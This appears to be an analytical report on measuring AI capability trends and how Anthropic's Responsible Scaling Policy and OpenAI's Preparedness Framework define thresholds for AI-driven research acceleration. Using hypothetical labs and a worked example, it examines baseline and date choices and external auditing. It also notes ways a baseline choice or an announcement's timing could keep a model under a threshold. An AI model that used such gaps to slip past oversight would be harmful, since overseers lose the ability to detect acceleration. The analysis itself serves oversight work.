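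Anthropic's tests for help with biological weapons use a fixed baseline rather than a trend. They compare what people can do with a new model to what they could do with the tools of 2023, so small improvements from one model to the next still add up.

Forecasters have the most freedom in choosing which dates to use. They can fit a trend line to release dates to predict when the public will get the next record-setting model, or to training dates to predict when a laboratory will have it. Release dates are usually more practical because outsiders can find them.

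### Anthropic's twofold threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The version that took effect on 8 July 2026 includes a threshold for automated AI research, which Anthropic's models can cross in two ways. They cross it if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. They also cross it if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of progress, which has two conditions:

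1. Anthropic observes or expects "double the rate of progress" in aggregate capabilities. The rate has to be double what the company would expect, and also double the "fastest rate of extended progress" it has seen without significant AI contributions to research. Extended means "over at least three model generations".
2. Automation of research or engineering could plausibly account for much of the doubling, so that continuing the trend would probably bring even greater acceleration.

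Doubling the rate means making two years of ordinary progress in one. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined gain of 9 times. At double the rate, the combined gain in a year would be 81 times.

The policy doesn't specify which models, dates or index to use. In its system cards, Anthropic has applied the test to its own record-setting models, using the AECI. Those are the right models to compare against for this question, but Anthropic plotted Mythos Preview by its announcement date, although it knows when it finished training each Claude.

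The policy also doesn't define a model generation. If each numbered family counts as one, three generations span more than two years. If each record-setting model counts, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview are three generations in less than five months. On the public ECI, Anthropic's best models gained 14.0 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Opus 4.6, while the three recent models gained 29.9 points a year. Doubling the first rate gives 28 points a year, and doubling the second gives about 60.

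The faster stretch might qualify as a baseline because Anthropic attributes the gains it can identify in Mythos Preview to human research. A jump that people achieved without much help from AI could therefore make the threshold harder for a later, AI-driven acceleration to reach. Anthropic could prevent this by publishing the baseline rate as a number.

An earlier version, from February 2026, did name a period. Its test was whether AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year", according to Anthropic's notes on the policy's revisions. Epoch AI's longer record doesn't go back to 2018, but it shows the frontier rising 8.3 points a year from December 2021 to April 2024 and 15.5 points a year afterwards. Two years of progress in one would be about 17 points at the earlier pace, barely more than the later pace already delivers, and 31 points at the later pace. A fixed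 period makes the test easy to check, but if the period is old, ordinary progress can come close to passing.

Readers had also asked whether the February wording meant doubling the rate of progress or doubling researchers' productivity. On 2 April, five days before announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic clarified that it meant progress. In a survey, Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI, but Anthropic calculated that this would less than double overall progress, partly because researchers still need compute to test their ideas. It estimated that doubling progress this way would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large.

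The July revision also clarified how to treat the case where human research runs into diminishing returns and AI makes up the difference, so the trend line stays straight. Progress would then be much faster than it would be without AI, but Anthropic decided that this doesn't cross the threshold, because the trend could simply continue.

That is reasonable for a rule meant to detect runaway self-improvement, but it limits what a straight line can show. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic argued that if capabilities overall aren't accelerating, it can be reasonably sure that AI isn't causing an acceleration. A straight line does rule out a visible feedback loop, but progress could still depend heavily on AI, and that dependence could turn into acceleration if the other causes of slowdown went away.

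### OpenAI's comparison with 2024

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) also defines its Critical level for AI self-improvement partly by comparing speeds. A model reaches this level if it is a superhuman research agent, or if it produces a generational improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and that pace lasts for several months. OpenAI's example of a generational improvement is the step from o1 to o3.

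The definition may change. Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

OpenAI's framework doesn't specify which dates to use for the rule, and the choice greatly changes the result in its example of o1 and o3. The version of o1 in Epoch AI's index came out on 17 December 2024, and OpenAI released o3 120 days later. A fifth of that gap is 24 days. But OpenAI announced o3 only three days after that version of o1 came out, and a fifth of three days is about 14 hours, which nobody would use. Training dates would fit best because the rule has to work for models that are never released. OpenAI requires safeguards at the Critical level "during development, irrespective of deployment plans".

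The choice of 2024 matters as much as the factor of five. OpenAI's best ECI score rose 16.5 points that year, from 126.2 to 142.7, because the company introduced reasoning models. Five times that pace is more than 80 points a year. In the year after GPT-4's release, the best score from any laboratory rose by only 0.3 points. Five times that pace is about 1.5 points a year, which is slower than any recent trend. A single year is an unreliable baseline when a laboratory releases only a few major models in it.

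| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Required speed-up | 2 times | 5 times |
| Reference set | Not stated; its system cards use its own models | Not stated; the example uses its own models |
| Date type | Not stated | Not stated |
| Baseline period | The fastest stretch of at least three generations without significant AI help | 2024 |
| Duration of the speed-up | Not stated; expecting it is enough | Several months |
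| Role of AI | Plausibly a substantial cause | The model causes the improvement |
| Approximate bar on the public ECI | 28 to 60 points a year | More than 80 points a year |

The last row is only a rough conversion, since neither company uses the public ECI in its rule. By that conversion, a pace fast enough to cross Anthropic's threshold could still be far below OpenAI's. A rival's progress would not count under either rule.

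### Two releases that split the rules

Suppose a regulator reviews any model at least three months ahead of trend. The frontier line is at 170 and rises 14 points a year. Two laboratories release models on the same day. Each has released three earlier models at six-month intervals, the last one six months ago.

| | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier scores | 146, 150, 154 | 129, 144, 159 |
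| New score | 164 | 174 |
| Score expected from its own lineage | 158 | 174 |
| Lead over its own trend | +6 points, 9 months | 0 |
| Lead over the frontier trend | −6 points, −5.1 months | +4 points, +3.4 months |

Laboratory A's release triggers a rule based on its own lineage but not one based on the frontier. The laboratory had been gaining 8 points a year and then gained 10 in six months, which is 2.5 times its earlier pace. A reviewer should ask whether something changed at the laboratory, which may have automated some of its research or adopted a method that its rivals already used. Customers and attackers gain little from the release, because better models already exist.

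Laboratory B triggers the frontier rule but not the own-lineage rule. It has been improving by 30 points a year for eighteen months and has just passed every other laboratory. Its rate of improvement hasn't changed, but people with access to its new model can do things they couldn't do with any earlier model. Companies that need to secure their software should react to this release, although a test for accelerating research would find nothing unusual.

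Laboratory B also shows a weakness in using the frontier for forecasts. None of its earlier models set a record, so the frontier line does not reflect its rapid rise. A forecaster who extended each laboratory's own line would have predicted this record. The frontier should remain the main baseline for forecasting records, but it is worth checking whether a trailing laboratory's line is about to cross it.

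### Who can check the result?

Anyone with the scores can check Laboratory B's lead over the frontier if the model's release date is public. Checking whether Laboratory A's research sped up is much harder, because only the laboratory knows when it trained its models, what else it has built and how much its staff relied on AI.

Outsiders can fit a line to Claude models' public scores, and those scores support Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview was above the earlier trend. Outsiders can't check the cause, because Anthropic's main evidence for it is interviews with the people who made the advances. Anthropic acknowledges that this is the evidence it can least substantiate in public, though it gave external reviewers more detail.

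The policy requires a full outside review of an Anthropic risk report only if Anthropic has concluded that a model crosses the threshold for automated research and the public version of the report leaves out important information. If Anthropic uses a baseline that keeps the model below the threshold, this requirement doesn't apply. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with some oversight of the company, can still request a review.

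Anthropic has promised to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any it has already analysed. The analysis would give outsiders an approximate date for the model, but the policy doesn't require Anthropic to disclose when the model was trained or its score on a public index.

An auditor with access to training records could check both. Kumari reports in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested company frameworks may eventually need to become mandatory standards, possibly with third-party auditors. For rules about the pace of research, auditors would need the dates and scores of unreleased models as well as the finished report.

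### One standard baseline or several?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both argued for common standards of evidence. Anthropic wants countries to harmonise theirs "to avoid a race to the bottom". OpenAI wrote that standards can create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. The argument also applies to trend lines, though neither company was discussing them.

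A single baseline would make claims from different laboratories comparable, and it would stop a laboratory from choosing whichever one suits it after seeing the result. A company may want a model to look ahead of trend when selling it but ordinary when assessing its risks. Depending on the baseline, Claude Fable 5 is four months ahead of Anthropic's trend or one month behind it.

Trying several baselines also produces more false alarms. A model that is exactly on trend has a 5% chance of landing above a 90% prediction interval. With five independent baselines, it has a 23% chance of landing above at least one of the intervals. Real baselines share models and scores, so the true figure would be lower, but still above 5%.

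The case for several baselines is that no single one answers every question. A frontier standard would miss Laboratory A, and an own-lineage standard would miss Laboratory B. A standard can also go out of date. If the field had settled on a trend line fitted to models without reasoning, every major release since 2025 would look like a huge jump. Laboratories could also plan around a single rule, for example by delaying an announcement until a slope ratio fell below the limit.

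The best compromise is to fix a small set of baselines in advance and report all of them for every release. The cross-laboratory frontier and the maker's own lineage would cover most needs, provided both use the same type of date and have a stated starting point. This removes most of the freedom to choose a baseline after seeing the results, without combining the answers to different questions into one number.

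A safety rule that uses more than one baseline must also specify how to combine them. Anthropic requires progress to double against both of its comparison rates, so the higher rate sets the threshold. This reduces false alarms but makes it easier to miss a real acceleration. Requiring a lead over only one baseline has the opposite effect. The looser rule is better for starting an investigation, which takes little effort, and the stricter one for measures as disruptive as halting development.

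### What a claim of a jump should state

Readers can check a claim that a model jumped ahead of trend only if the claim includes enough detail to redraw the trend line. The table gives that detail for Fable 5.

| What to state | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|
| Measure and score | 162.5 on the ECI, September 2026 edition (90% interval 159.3 to 165.8) |
| Reference set | The nine Claude models that set a record for Anthropic, from Claude 3 Opus to Opus 4.6 |
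| Date type | General availability for every model |
| Period | March 2024 to February 2026 |
| Lead | +4.6 points, or 4.0 months (1.2 to 6.8 months from error in the score alone) |
| Alternative: add Mythos Preview to the baseline | +2.3 months |
| Alternative: cross-laboratory frontier | +0.5 points, or about two weeks, within the 90% prediction interval |

Reports need to give the lead in both points and months. Laboratory A's model was 6 points ahead of both of its trend lines, but that lead equaled 9 months of progress on one line and about 5 months on the other.

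The interval should also cover uncertainty about the trend line. The range of 1.2 to 6.8 months covers only the error in Fable 5's score, so the full range is wider. If a rule depends on research speed, the claim should also give the lead by training date, which only Anthropic can calculate for Fable 5.

A headline based on the table could say that Fable 5 was about four months ahead of Anthropic's trend up to February 2026 and on trend for the whole field.
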